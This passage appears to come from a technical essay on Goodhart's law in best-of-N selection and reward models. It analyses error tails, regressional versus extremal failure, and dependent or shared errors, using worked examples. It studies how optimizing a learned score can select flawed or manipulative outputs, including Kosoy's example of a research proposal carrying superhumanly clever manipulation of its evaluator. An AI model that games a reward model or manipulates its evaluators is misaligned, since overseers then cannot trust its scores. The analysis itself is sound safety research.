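which is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of true value. By their figures, a correlation of 0.9 means keeping no less than the top 49%, and 0.99 means no less than the top 14%. To keep only the top 1%, the correlation would have to be 0.99995.

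Their own model does not support numbers this strict. In it, V is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is independent and follows a power law, with an index of 2.5 in their plots. At a correlation of 0.9, the exact formulas give the highest average true value, 0.90, when about the top 10% is kept. Keeping the top 49% gives only 0.75, and the average does not fall back to 0.75 until selection narrows to the top 0.7%.

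The rule comes from a theorem about one particular threshold, the maximum of V plus the smallest possible error. Above it, even the best option needs more than the minimum error to pass. For small errors with index a, the fraction of options that pass is

√((a − 2)/a) × √(1/ρ² − 1) / √12.

The √12 comes from the standard deviation of V, which is 1/√12 when V is uniform between 0 and 1. The published theorem omits the √12 and has a/(a − 2) in place of (a − 2)/a. With both errors corrected, the fraction at a correlation of 0.9 is about 6% when the index is 2.5, and at most 14% for any index.

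The next table compares the rule with the fraction that actually gives the highest average true value. It includes the exponential error and the two worlds of the running example.

| True value and error | Correlation | Rule's fraction | Best fraction | Average true value: rule's fraction, best fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, power law with index 2.5 | 0.9 | 48% | 10% | 0.75, 0.90 |
| Uniform, power law with index 2.5 | 0.99 | 14% | 3.5% | 0.92, 0.97 |
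| Uniform, exponential | 0.9 | 48% | Anything up to 14% | 0.74, 0.86 |
| Normal, Student t (Student world) | 0.71 | 100% | 3% | 0, 1.40 |
| Normal, normal (normal world) | 0.71 | 100% | The smaller the better | 0, no limit |

Following the rule in the running example would mean not selecting at all, although the top 3% of options in the Student world are worth 1.40 on average and a random option is worth 0. Because the correlation is the same in both worlds, following the rule would also mean not selecting in the normal world, where more selection always helps.

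Even with the corrected constant, the formula requires a uniform V with a hard maximum, an independent power-law error that is never negative, and errors much smaller than the range of V. Using it also requires knowing the index a, which can't be determined from the correlation. El-Mhamdi and Hoang leave open whether the rule is robust.

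## Regressional and extremal Goodhart effects

The theorems about tails assume that error is independent of true value. Selection can also fail because the top-scoring options differ from the ones on which people checked the score. Writers on Goodhart's law call this extremal failure, and call failure from ordinary noise regressional. The two are harder to tell apart than their names suggest, and the shape of the error's tail is not enough to distinguish them.

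Both names come from Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety. Garrabrant's post *Goodhart Taxonomy*, from December 2017, proposed at least four ways in which a measure can fail once someone selects on it. As MIRI's *New paper* (2018) explains, David Manheim then helped to write up the taxonomy as a paper. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, define the two effects roughly as follows:

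- Regressional: the score is imperfect, so selecting for a high score also selects for error.
- Extremal: selection reaches options where the relation between score and true value that held among ordinary options no longer holds.

The other two effects are causal, where someone changes the score by interfering with the system (for example, a teacher altering grades), and adversarial, where someone with different goals exploits the score. Regressional and extremal effects require only selection, so they matter most for best-of-N.

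Height as a measure of basketball ability illustrates both effects. The average player in the NBA, the top American league, is about 6 ft 7 in tall, but Lewis (2015) points out in *Why the tails come apart* that many thousands of American men are taller than that and do not play in the league. Speed, skill and practice also matter, and a man chosen for height alone will probably be ordinary in those, which is the regressional effect. The extremal effect appears at the height of Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 ft 11 in, where the usual relation between height and ability no longer holds. He grew so tall because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk.

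### Inadequate models and changes of regime

Manheim and Garrabrant divide the extremal effect into two forms. In one, called model insufficiency, a simplified model fits ordinary options well and extreme options badly. Suppose that a beam of thickness x has a true value of 10x − x², and that engineers test only beams with x between 0 and 1. If the tests are evenly spread, the best-fitting straight line is 9x + 1/6, which is off by at most 1/6 in that range. The engineers then use this line to choose among beams up to x = 10. The thickest beam gets the top score, about 90, but its true value is 0. The best beam, at x = 5, has a true value of 25 but scores only about 45.

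In the other form, a change of regime, the relation differs between regions. A wind gauge may read too low in winds faster than it was built for. The underlying process may also change. Wind speed depends on height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer, so a rule that is correct at low altitudes fails higher up.

Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model of a regime change adds one constant to the score below a boundary and a different constant above it. Suppose true value equals the score up to 80 and is 30 points below the score after that. A design that scores 81 is then worth only 51, but one that scores 120 is worth 90. True value drops once and then keeps rising with the score, so an extremal effect need not end badly if selection is hard enough and some designs score high enough to make up the loss.

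They represent an inadequate model's score as the option's true value plus an error that is a fixed function of the option. But a trained reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, so all of its error has this form. The error looks random only because the options are drawn at random. The formula therefore doesn't separate an inadequate model from noise. The difference depends on whether the error behaves differently among the options that selection favours.

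### Tails that come apart

Manheim and Garrabrant treat "tails come apart" as another name for the regressional effect. The phrase comes from a 2014 essay by Gregory Lewis about why the people most extreme on a predictor are seldom the most extreme on the outcome it predicts.

Lewis explains this geometrically. If score and true value are jointly normal, the contours of equally likely pairs are ellipses, and the point on an ellipse with the highest score is not the point with the highest true value. In the normal world, the correlation is 0.71. With both quantities measured in standard deviations, the highest-scoring point on the ellipse that reaches a score of 3 has a true value of 2.1. The highest true value on that ellipse is 3, at a point with a score of 2.1.

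Lewis also attributes such ellipses to the fact that most outcomes depend on many factors. Someone at the extreme of one factor is probably unremarkable in the rest. Far more people are slightly less extreme on that factor, and a few of them excel at everything else.

In the normal world the tails come apart in this way, yet nothing reverses, because expected true value is always half the score.

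This is awkward for the taxonomy, because Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship between the goal and its measure. In the normal world only the correlation within the top group collapses. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional kind doesn't feel like what the original law was about, and that any definition wide enough to include it is very broad. For normal errors this seems right. (A later alternative, by Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, sorts the causes along different lines.)

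Lewis also mentions two possible extremal explanations, trade-offs and biological limits, for why the highest values of one trait often don't coincide with the highest values of a correlated one. Very tall players, for example, might be worse because their height makes them slow or prone to injury. So the fact that the best players are not the tallest fits either a regressional or an extremal explanation. To tell which applies, we would need to know whether average ability keeps rising with height or starts to fall.

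### Hard cases

Even a fall in expected true value at high scores does not settle whether the effect is regressional or extremal. In the Student world, the error is independent of true value, so the effect is regressional on Garrabrant's original account, which allows noise of any distribution. But expected true value rises only up to a score of about 3 and then falls. Someone who fitted a line to the ordinary scores would conclude that the relation no longer held at extreme scores, which is the definition of extremal Goodhart.

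Manheim and Garrabrant avoid the overlap only by assuming normal noise in their regressional model. They say that an option with a large score will probably have both a large true value and a large error. That holds for normal noise, but in the Student world an option that scores 10 probably has an ordinary true value and a large error.

The label also depends on what the observer can see. In the earlier mixture of two normal errors, 10% of options, regardless of true value, have much larger errors than the rest, and expected true value falls as scores rise over a long range. Suppose the 10% are bridges built from a new material that the simulator handles poorly. An engineer who knows this will call the fall extremal, because the high scorers come from a region where the simulator is unreliable. Another engineer, who has the same calibration curve but sees only the scores and true values,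 will call it independent noise with an odd distribution.

The Student world has the same ambiguity. A Student t error has the same distribution as a normal error whose standard deviation varies from option to option. Half of all options have a standard deviation below 0.65, but for options that score 10 it is typically about 5. If some visible feature of the options revealed the standard deviation, the fall would look like the result of moving into a region where scores are less reliable.

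An extremal effect can produce the same rise and fall without heavy-tailed noise. Suppose that, for the jointly normal pair above, physical limits rule out every option with U² + V² greater than 25. This has almost no effect on ordinary options, and the expected true value at a score of 3 is still 2.1. It rises to 2.4 at a score of 4, then falls to 1.9 at 4.5, 0.8 at 4.9 and 0 at the maximum score of 5, because only options with a true value near 0 can score that high.

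Suppose a simulator's errors never exceed 3 points for bridges with spans up to 200 metres. If all the designs are in that range, the top-scoring design is within 6 points of the best one. But suppose one design in 1,000 has a longer span, and the simulator overrates those by 50 points. A pool of 10,000 designs will contain about ten of them, and the top-scoring design could be up to 53 points worse than the best. This is an extremal failure even though the error is bounded everywhere, and bounded errors have the lightest possible tails. Discarding the long spans restores the 6-point guarantee for the remaining designs.

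### The argument that tail shape decides the outcome

The case for judging a score by the tail of its error rests on three premises:

1. The score is true value plus error.
2. Error is independent of true value.
3. Optimizing for a score is like drawing options from a fixed source and keeping only those with high scores.

If all three premises hold, the tails of V and X largely determine what very strong selection achieves, as the theorems for independent error show. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* says that independence and the idea that selection acts like conditioning are very strong assumptions that real life violates. It also questions the first premise.

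The first premise is true by definition, but the error X, defined as the score U minus the true value V, may not be a meaningful quantity. The essay concedes that the world may contain only pairs of scores and true values, with X an artificial construction. It calls the framing relatively natural but does not argue for it.

The tail of an error predicts the outcome only on a scale where the error is independent of true value, and there may be no such scale. Suppose true value V and error X are independent and normal, and the score is U = V + X. Replacing every score U with e^U keeps the ranking the same, so the winner is the same and its true value still rises without limit as the number of candidates N grows. But the new error, e^U − V, is heavy-tailed. This doesn't contradict the theorems about heavy-tailed error, because they assume the error is independent of V and the new error is not.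 Some scores have a dependent error from the start. For example, if a score is unrelated to true value but has the same variance, the correlation between X and V is −0.71.

In some cases, though, the error has a natural meaning. Some features of a research plan, such as a sound solution to a hard problem, make it better and raise its rating, while others, such as an optimistic tone, raise only the rating. If the features' contributions to the rating add up and the two sets are unrelated, the error X is the contribution of the second set. Whether real ratings work like this is an empirical question. The calibration curve avoids this question because it uses only the ranks of the scores.

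In a review published with *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of AI alignment, disputes the premise that a measure's error is independent of true value. Kosoy argues that a measure typically fails because it tracks true value in the ordinary domain that led people to choose it, but elsewhere may be unrelated to true value or even run against it. For example, smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but not in a world full of lifelike dummies. Similarly, an expert can usually judge a research proposal, but not one that contains superhumanly clever manipulation. Kosoy does not expect such errors to look like independent random noise.

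Part of the essay's defence is that it was meant to cover only the regressional case. The essay also notes that dependence can help, since some very good plans are easy to evaluate, such as a formal proof that a computer can check. Independence is also a favourable assumption in one respect, because selection with independent error can never do worse than a random draw. The theorem for heavy tails shows that even under this assumption, selection can still be no better than a random draw, with no change of domain and no manipulation.

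That reply supports the warning about heavy tails better than the reassurance about light ones. If Kosoy is right about how measures usually fail, a light tail of errors among ordinary options gives little assurance that the top-scoring option is good, as the bridge simulator example shows. The warning can also fail when error and quality are not independent, because huge errors that occur only on excellent options would do no harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi address this weakness with a formal account that does not assume independence.

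The third premise, that optimizing is like conditioning, directly describes best-of-N and thresholds, but training is different. The essay points out that stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model in small steps, favours some solutions over others for reasons unrelated to their scores. It also cites the finding of Gao and colleagues that, for a given amount of optimization, reinforcement learning moves much further from the original model than best-of-N does, measured by KL divergence. The essay argues that someone who relies on training to avoid the problem needs a reason to expect it to differ from conditioning in the ways that matter. That is a sensible burden of proof, but it does not establish that the theorems apply to training.

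Kosoy raises two more points about this premise. One is that the theorems depend on a distribution of options, and the essay doesn't explain what that distribution represents. In best-of-N it is the source, and changing the source can change the tail of the error, so it makes little sense to call a scoring model's errors heavy-tailed without naming a source. For example, a simulator's errors may be light-tailed on conventional bridges and heavy-tailed on experimental ones.

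The other is that an optimizer often works with a learned approximation of the score. A reward model, for instance, is trained to predict human ratings, so its total error is the error in the ratings plus its error in predicting them. Ratings from 1 to 10 can't be wrong by more than 9 points on that scale, but the prediction error may have no such limit. If the two errors are independent and the prediction error is subexponential, the prediction error will account for nearly all of the very large total errors.

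### What the curve shows and which tests tell the effects apart

The cases above give these calibration curves:

| Case | Usual label | Average true value as the score rises |
|---|---|---|
| Independent normal error | Regressional | Rises throughout |
| Independent Student t error | Regressional | Rises, then returns towards the average |
| Normal pair with a physical limit | Extremal | Rises, then returns to the average |
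| Straight line fitted to thin beams | Extremal | Rises, then falls below the average |
| Constant shift at a boundary | Extremal | Drops once, then rises again |

If average true value rises and then falls as the score increases, the error cannot be both normal and independent of true value, but the effect could still be regressional or extremal. The average true value of all options above a threshold is stronger evidence. If it is below the average of the source, the error cannot be independent of true value. With thicknesses spread evenly from 0 to 10, the average beam is worth 16.7, while the top tenth by score are worth 4.7 on average. *Constructing Goodhart* remarks that it is surprisingly hard to build a model in which optimizing something almost right is worse than not optimizing at all. Random noise does not produce this result, but the beam example does because both the error and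 the score grow steadily with thickness.

When the average stays above that of the source, other observations can help. If a checker can establish which answers are right, one can compare the scores of right and wrong answers. If error is independent of true value, the two distributions differ only by a shift. A difference in shape means either that error depends on true value or that the scores need a different scale. One can also check whether the top scorers come mostly from one kind of option, such as long answers or long bridges. This check would have exposed the new material in the earlier example, where comparing good options with bad ones would have found nothing.

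Scoring the winner again can separate noise from a systematic fault if the second score's error is independent of the first. In the Student world, an option that scores 10 would average only 0.42 from an independent second rater. The thickest beam would score well again, because engineers who repeated their tests on thin beams would fit nearly the same line. A high second score can therefore mean that the option is good or that both scores share a fault, and only a direct check of true value can distinguish the two.

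New data from the top of the range also has different effects in the two cases. Once the engineers test thick beams, they can replace the line with a curve and find the best beam at x = 5. In the Student world, more data would show that a score of 3 is better than a score of 10, but it would not remove the noise in each score.

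## Error that depends on true value or is shared between options

"Correlated error" can mean two things. The error X can be related to the true value V, as when a simulator overrates weak bridge designs more than strong ones. Selection can then do worse than a random draw. The errors of different designs can also be related to each other, as when the simulator uses the wrong wind speed and scores every design too high or every design too low. This is often harmless, because best-of-N only compares options with one another.

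### When true value and error are jointly normal

The simplest kind of dependence leaves V and X jointly normal but lets them be correlated. Let a be the variance of V, b the variance of X and c their covariance, and let both means be 0. The covariance of V with the score U is then a + c, and the variance of U is a + b + 2c, so

E[V | U] = U × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

When c = 0, this is the earlier formula for independent error. Majka and El-Mhamdi's result for this case requires V to have a larger variance than X. They conclude that when both tails are light, dependence does not change the kind of Goodhart effect that occurs.

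That conclusion holds only under the condition on the variances. If the sellers of poor products spend the most on winning over reviewers, for example, we might have a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5. The slope is then −0.5/2 = −0.25, so each extra point of score predicts a quarter of a point less true value. Even though both tails are as light as in the normal world, the winner among 100 options is worth −0.9 on average and the winner among 10,000 is worth −1.4, while a random option is worth 0.

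The slope is positive whenever c is greater than −a. This always holds when V has a larger variance than X, because |c| is at most √(ab), which is less than a when b is less than a. But V doesn't need to have the larger variance. If X has four times the variance of V, selection still works as long as their correlation is above −0.5.

This kind of failure is easy to detect. Under joint normality the slope is the same at every score, so if selection will fail at the top, scores are already negatively correlated with true value among ordinary options. In the example that correlation is −0.35, which a small test would reveal.

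Majka and El-Mhamdi also find that negative covariance raises expected true value and positive covariance lowers it. This holds at a given score threshold when V has the larger variance, but the effect can reverse when the number of options is fixed. The next table uses a = 4 and b = 1.

| Covariance of V and X | True value per point of score | Correlation of score and true value | Expected true value, best of 100 |
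|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 4.3 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 4.7 |

With negative covariance, each extra point of score predicts a larger gain in true value, but the scores vary less, so fewer options reach any given threshold. The result of best-of-N depends only on the correlation in the third column, not on the score's units, and that correlation is highest when the covariance is positive.

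In the first row the slope is 1, as it is whenever c = −b, so the score is right on average at every level. Models fitted to predict true value tend towards this pattern, because a good prediction pulls extreme estimates towards the average. Their errors are then negatively correlated with V even though nothing is wrong with the models. Dependence between error and true value is therefore normal, and its form is what matters for selection.

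### When the spread of the error varies with true value

The error can also average zero at every true value but be more variable at some true values than at others. Let σ(v) be the standard deviation of a normal error on options worth v. At a score s, the logarithm of the relative weight of v includes the term

−(s − v)² / (2σ(v)²) = −s²/(2σ(v)²) + sv/σ(v)² − v²/(2σ(v)²).

If σ is constant, the s² term is the same for every v and cancels, so the next term, which is proportional to s, favours options with higher true value. If σ varies, the s² term does not cancel. At high scores it outweighs the other terms and favours the options with the widest error, regardless of their true value.

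Gui and colleagues prove that if V is bounded, σ is continuous and the error is widest at exactly one true value, then the expected true value of the winner approaches that value as N grows. If that value is below the average, picking the top scorer from enough options does worse on average than picking at random.

The next table shows how quickly this can happen. V is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the error is normal with mean 0. Each entry is the probability that an option with a given score has V = 1.

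| Score | Spread 1 for both | Spread 1.5 if V = 0, 1 if V = 1 | Spread 1 if V = 0, 1.5 if V = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 65% | 52% |
| 2 | 82% | 69% | 80% |
| 3 | 92% | 60% | 96% |
| 4 | 97% | 37% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 99% | 12% | 99.98% |

In the middle column, about one option in 390 scores above 4, and only 26% of those have V = 1, compared with half of randomly drawn options. Selecting at this level, which best-of-N routinely reaches, is therefore worse than choosing at random, even though every error is normal and unbiased. In the last column, the good options have the wider errors, so a high score is better evidence of a good option than it would be with equal spreads.

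Gui and colleagues ran 12 simulated settings with V spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73. In the six where the spread of the error grew with V, the true value of the chosen option was always highest at N = 512, the largest number tried. In the six where the spread shrank as V grew, true value clearly declined in four as N increased. In the worst case it fell by 1.94 from its peak and ended below the average of a random draw. In one of the settings where true value declined, the better of two random options still scored higher 83% of the time, so a test on pairs would have shown little sign of the problem.

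For example, if a score has a percentage error, so that U = V(1 + noise), the spread of the error is proportional to |V|. Suppose true values run from −3, for options that do serious harm, to 2. The error is widest at −3, so with normal noise, selection eventually picks the most harmful options.

The tail of the pooled errors cannot show any of this. Exchanging the two spreads in the table above does not change the overall distribution of errors, yet the winner's expected true value approaches 0 in one case and 1 in the other.

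### When smaller errors make selection worse

Making a model more accurate on good options can make selection worse. Suppose true value is standard normal and the error is independent and normal with variance 4. Expected true value is then one fifth of the score, so it grows without limit as the score rises. If the error is then removed from every option whose true value is outside the range −1 to 1, no error is larger than before, and the score is exactly right for every option worth more than 1. But expected true value now approaches 1 as the score rises, because nearly all very high scores come from options inside that range with large errors.

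An option can now reach a high score s in two ways. It can be worth s and have no error, with a density proportional to e^(−s²/2), or it can be worth between −1 and 1 and have a large error, with a density of order e^(−s²/8). The second becomes far more likely as s grows, so nearly all the top scorers have true values between −1 and 1.

It is tempting to conclude that their average returns to 0, the middle of that range. But normal error still favours the better options within it. At a score s, the relative weight of v between −1 and 1 is proportional to

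e^(−v²/2) × e^(−(s − v)²/8), which is proportional to e^(sv/4 − 5v²/8).

As the score s grows, the factor e^(sv/4) shifts the weight towards the upper end of the range, so expected true value slowly approaches 1, with a shortfall of about 4/s. Expected true value is 0.56 at a score of 10 and 0.89 at a score of 40. Making most of the extreme options easier to judge has capped expected true value at 1, when it previously grew without limit.

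With independent error, a very good option usually needs a large error in its favor to get the top score. If the model scores that option exactly, its true value alone has to exceed the inflated scores of ordinary options.

The ceiling can also be below the average. Suppose the error has variance 4 for options worth between −2 and −1, and every other option has no error. Expected true value then approaches −1 as the score rises. About one option in 9,500 scores above 5. More than 99% of these come from that range, and their average true value is about −1.3. The light-tail theorem of Kwa and colleagues guarantees unlimited improvement only because it assumes that the error has the same distribution at every true value.

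### Right answers against wrong answers

Yano and colleagues consider right and wrong answers competing for the top score, with both sets of scores normally distributed. They show that the set with the higher mean has the advantage at small N, but the set with the larger standard deviation wins at large N, however much lower its mean is. The chance that the top-scoring answer is right therefore rises and then falls as N grows when right answers have the higher mean and wrong answers have the larger standard deviation.

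To estimate where wrong answers catch up, Yano and colleagues use √(2 ln N) for the height of the largest of N standard normal draws. Setting the two maxima equal and solving for N gives

N = exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)).

In their measurements, a reward model called RAMO scored answers that Llama 3 8B, a small language model from Meta, gave to school-level mathematics problems. Right answers had a mean score of −2.8 and a variance of 0.49, and wrong answers had a mean of −4.0 and a variance of 1.4. The means differ by 1.2 and the standard deviations by 0.48, so the formula gives N = 22.

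If the scores were exactly normal and half of all answers were right, best-of-N would give these results:

| N | Chance that the winner is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 7 | 75% |
| 22 | 71% |
| 100 | 59% |
| 1,000 | 31% |

Accuracy peaks at about N = 7 and falls back to 50% only at some N above 200. The formula gives 22, which matches neither point. Yano and colleagues warn that it is a rough scale and not the exact best N. The mismatch arises mainly because √(2 ln N) overstates the largest normal draw when N is small. The maxima are equal at 2.5 standard deviations, and about one normal draw in 150 exceeds that level, not one in 22. The formula also leaves out the share of answers that are right.

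The estimate is very sensitive to the difference in spread. For another reward model, on competition mathematics, the means differed by 3.3 and the standard deviations were 3.1 and 3.3. The formula gives an N of around 10^48, so wrong answers would never catch up in practice. A slightly larger difference in the standard deviations would make N vastly smaller, and such differences are hard to measure well with small samples.

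Real scores are also not exactly normal. In the RAMO case, both sets of scores had shorter right tails than left tails, so a normal curve with the same variance probably overestimates how high the best wrong answers score. The calculation shows that this kind of dependence could explain a decline at moderate N without any heavy tail, but not that a decline occurred.

If right answers have the larger spread, best-of-N improves much faster than it does with equal spreads. Yano and colleagues show that the chance of a wrong winner then falls like a power of N, apart from slower factors, with exponent

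(spread of right answers / spread of wrong answers)² − 1.

For a ratio of 1.5, the exponent is 1.25, so multiplying N by 10 cuts the chance of a wrong winner by a factor of roughly 18 or more. With equal spreads, that chance falls more slowly than any power of N.

### True value that falls without limit

When V is bounded, selection can do no worse than the lowest true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where V has no lower bound and expected true value falls without limit. In their example, the error has the same mean and variance at every true value, and only the shape of its tail differs.

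The best possible option is worth 0, and the probability density at a true value of −d is e^(−d), so an average option is worth −1. The error has a power-law upper tail whose index depends on the true value:

3 + 1/(1 + d).

The index is 4 for the best options and approaches 3 for very bad ones, so worse options have heavier tails. At each true value, El-Mhamdi and Hoang then add a chance of one fixed negative error to bring the mean error to zero, and rescale the errors so that the variances match.

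Suppose the threshold is t times the scale of the errors. An option worth −d passes with a probability of about t^(−3 − 1/(1 + d)). Multiplying by the density e^(−d) and dropping the factor t^(−3), which is the same for every option, gives the relative number of such options among those that pass:

e^(−d) × t^(−1/(1 + d)).

The first factor is larger for good options because bad ones are rare, while the second is larger for bad options because their errors have heavier tails. The product is largest where 1 + d = √(ln t). As t grows, this point moves to larger d, and expected true value falls without limit.

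However, the true value of the top scorers falls extremely slowly as the threshold rises. When the threshold is a million times the scale of the errors, fewer than one option in 10^18 passes, and the average true value of those that do is only about −3.5. The most common true value among the top scorers doesn't reach −10 until the threshold is more than 10^52 times the scale of the errors. The construction proves that matching means and variances gives no protection in the limit, but in this case nobody could select hard enough for it to do much harm. The earlier example, with errors only between −2 and −1, does comparable damage when one option in 9,500 passes.

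### Whether lighter tails can be worse

With independent error, a heavier tail makes the limiting outcome worse or leaves it unchanged. Majka and El-Mhamdi present a case of dependent error that seems to reverse this, because true value falls faster when the error has a lighter tail.

In their example V has a unit exponential distribution, so it is never negative and averages 1. The error X has a smallest value η and follows a power law with index k. Given that an option is worth v, the probability that its error exceeds x is

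e^(−v(y − 1)), where y = (x/η)^k.

Options with very low true values are thus the ones with enormous errors. As the threshold t rises, expected true value falls towards 0, the worst possible value, at the rate (η/t)^k. When k is larger, the tail is lighter and expected true value falls faster.

But a larger k also means fewer options pass the threshold. Multiplying the probability above by the density e^(−v) gives e^(−vy), so a fraction 1/y of options have error above x, and their average true value is also 1/y. When the errors are large compared with V, the score is nearly all error and the same relation holds for scores. If selection keeps a fraction q of the options, the kept options therefore have an average true value of about q, whatever the tail index is. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's expansions, the fraction kept and the expected true value likewise have the same leading term.

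Suppose that the smallest error is 100:

| Index of the error's tail | Fraction above a threshold of 1,000 | Average true value above 1,000 | Threshold for the top 1% | Average true value of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.0001 | 316 | 0.01 |

At the same threshold, the lighter tail looks a hundred times worse, but only because selection is a hundred times stricter. When the same fraction of options is selected, the two tails are equally bad.

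Changing the index stretches or compresses the errors without changing their order, so the same options come out on top. For best-of-N, the winner's expected true value is almost exactly 2/(N + 1) for every index, which is 1 for a random draw and 0.02 for the best of 100. The failure comes entirely from how errors depend on true value, not from the tail.

The result is therefore correct for someone who fixes a score threshold in advance, but it does not show that a lighter tail is more dangerous for someone who chooses among a given number of options.

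### Dependence that helps

Dependence can also improve selection, as it did when good options had the wider errors, and even heavy tails can help. Suppose half of all answers are right, and the scores of right and wrong answers follow power laws with indices 2 and 3, respectively, and a smallest value of 1. Both tails are heavy, but the one for right answers is heavier. The formulas of Yano and colleagues imply that the winner is right about 95% of the time among 1,000 answers and about 99.4% of the time among 100,000. Someone who looked only at the scores would see a heavy tail and might wrongly expect selection to fail.

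It can also help if some good options are easy to check, such as plans with a formal proof, but accuracy on good options is not enough by itself. Suppose the model scores every right answer at exactly 1, with no error, and its scores for wrong answers are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then 16% of wrong answers score above 1, so when N is large the top-scoring answer is almost always wrong.

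Easy checking helps when it stops bad options from getting high scores. If a rater never gives more than 6 out of 10 to a plan without a proof, and gives more than 6 to every good plan with a valid proof, then a bad plan can win only if no good plan with a proof is among the options. The rule caps how much the rater can overrate a bad plan. The rater may underrate many good plans that lack proofs, but that does much less harm, because selection needs only one good option to get the highest score.

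In all the cases so far, which options dominate above a high threshold depends on how common they are and how likely they are to pass it. A dependence between error and true value is useful only if it makes large positive errors rarer on bad options than on good ones. Measuring the overall size or tail of the errors does not show whether this is the case.

### Why the most successful may not be the best

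Researchers who study organizations faced the same problem when they asked whether to learn from the most successful performers. Here, V is skill, U is the observed result and X is luck. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) reviews several models of this kind.

In a 1991 model by James March, many firms compete, and each firm's performance has a normal distribution with its own mean and variance. As the number of competitors grows, the top performer is increasingly likely to be the firm with the highest variance, whatever its mean. Gui and colleagues' theorem about the spread of errors has the same logic. Liu and Tsay add that competition gives weak firms a reason to take large risks, since they could not otherwise come first. The firms themselves then create the harmful dependence of error on true value, because the least skilled firms have the most variable luck.

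In a 2012 model by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu, past success also makes future success more likely, as when a popular song gains listeners because it is already popular. The strength of this effect varies more between performers than skill does. Where it is strong, a little early luck can grow into enormous success. Denrell explains that an extreme result therefore mainly indicates a strong rich-get-richer effect. As a result, the top performers have lower expected skill than those just below them.

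Liu and Tsay tested this idea on 8,297 acts in the American Billboard 100 chart between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 placed their next single between 40 and 45 on average. Acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best predicted position for their next single. The next chart position is an imperfect measure of talent because it also depends on luck and promotion. But a big hit usually brings more promotion for the next single, which should have favoured the top acts.

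In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens find that average skill among the survivors of selection can rise and then fall even when skill is unrelated to risk-taking and performance is just skill plus noise. Such a pattern therefore does not prove that luck depends on skill. This fits the earlier result that independent error can make average true value fall as scores rise over some range, if the error's density is not log-concave.

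Expected quality can also fall below the very top of the range. Denrell and Liu, in *The Outcome-Quality Dip*, show that a higher market share can indicate lower expected quality when consumers care about popularity as well as quality. In Liu and Tsay's model of academic citations, the dip lies in the middle because moderately high citation counts mostly go to mediocre papers with lucky starts, while papers with slightly fewer citations are likely to be better ones that started badly. A calibration curve can then change direction more than once, and stopping at the first decline would miss the better options higher up.

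### Errors that every option shares

Suppose now that the errors of different options are related to one another. In the simplest case, all the options in a pool share the same shift C, and each option i also has an error Z of its own:

U(i) = V(i) + C + Z(i).

When we compare two options, the shared error C appears in both scores and cancels. If a reward model overrates every answer to one question by 5 points, best-of-N returns the same answer as it would without the shift. This is true for any distribution of C, however heavy its tail.

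If options share part of their error, only the rest affects selection. In the normal world with independent errors, the winner among 100 options is worth 1.77 on average. If half of the error's variance comes from a shift that all the options share, the winner is worth 2.05. If three quarters does, it is worth 2.24, and if all of it does, the winner is the best option drawn, worth 2.51. When every pair of options has the same error correlation, the error variance that affects selection is the total multiplied by one minus that correlation.

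This protection does not extend to a fixed score threshold, because a large shared shift can make every option pass or none. It also does not cover comparisons between pools. If a company picks the best answer to each of 1,000 questions and then publishes the one with the highest score, the shifts of different questions no longer cancel. The published answer may come from the question where the reward model's scores were shifted upward the most.

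Shared shifts can also mislead anyone measuring tails. If the shift varies from question to question and has a heavy tail, the errors pooled over many questions will have a heavy tail too, even if the errors within each question are light-tailed. To learn about best-of-N, we have to examine the errors within each question.

### Errors that groups of options share

Often only some of the options share an error. A simulator may misjudge all suspension bridges in one way and all arch bridges in another, and a reward model may overrate every answer that uses a particular argument. The shared error then cancels when comparing options within a group, but not when comparing options from different groups.

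In a variant of the Student world, the options come in groups of 10 that share the same error, while their true values are still independent and normal. Within each group, the option with the highest true value also has the highest score. As the number of groups grows, the heavy-tailed error determines which group wins, and that group is no better than a random one. But the winning option is still the best of the 10 in its group, so its expected true value approaches 1.54, the average maximum of 10 standard normal draws, instead of the 0 it approaches when errors are independent.

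This benefit requires true value to vary within groups, because choosing the best of 10 nearly identical designs achieves little. It also requires the members' individual errors to be light-tailed. If each option has a group error and an individual error with equally heavy tails, a group of 10 has 10 chances of a huge individual error for every chance of a huge group error. Most extreme scores then come from individual errors, and the winner's average true value is much closer to 0.

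If the source contains only a fixed number of groups, the largest group error stops growing once every group has appeared among the draws. If there are also no individual errors, the error is bounded, and the guarantee for bounded errors applies. But the bound may be very large, so it can take a huge number of draws before true value determines the outcome.

Extreme value theory measures the grouping of large errors with a number called the extremal index, written θ, which lies between 0 and 1. For a long sequence of errors in which distant members are nearly independent, the probability that the largest of N is at most x is approximately

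e^(−θ N T(x)),

where x is high and T is the tail of a single error. Independent errors have θ = 1. If each error appears 10 times, θ is 1/10. In general, 1/θ is the average number of errors in a cluster above a very high level, when θ is positive.

The largest of N clustered errors therefore behaves like the largest of θN independent ones. With θ = 1/10, the largest of 10,000 normal errors is typically 3.1 standard deviations instead of 3.7. For a power law with index 3, the typical largest error falls by a factor of 10^(1/3), or about 2.2. As long as θ is positive, the largest error still grows in the same way with N, so clustering does not turn a heavy tail into a light one.

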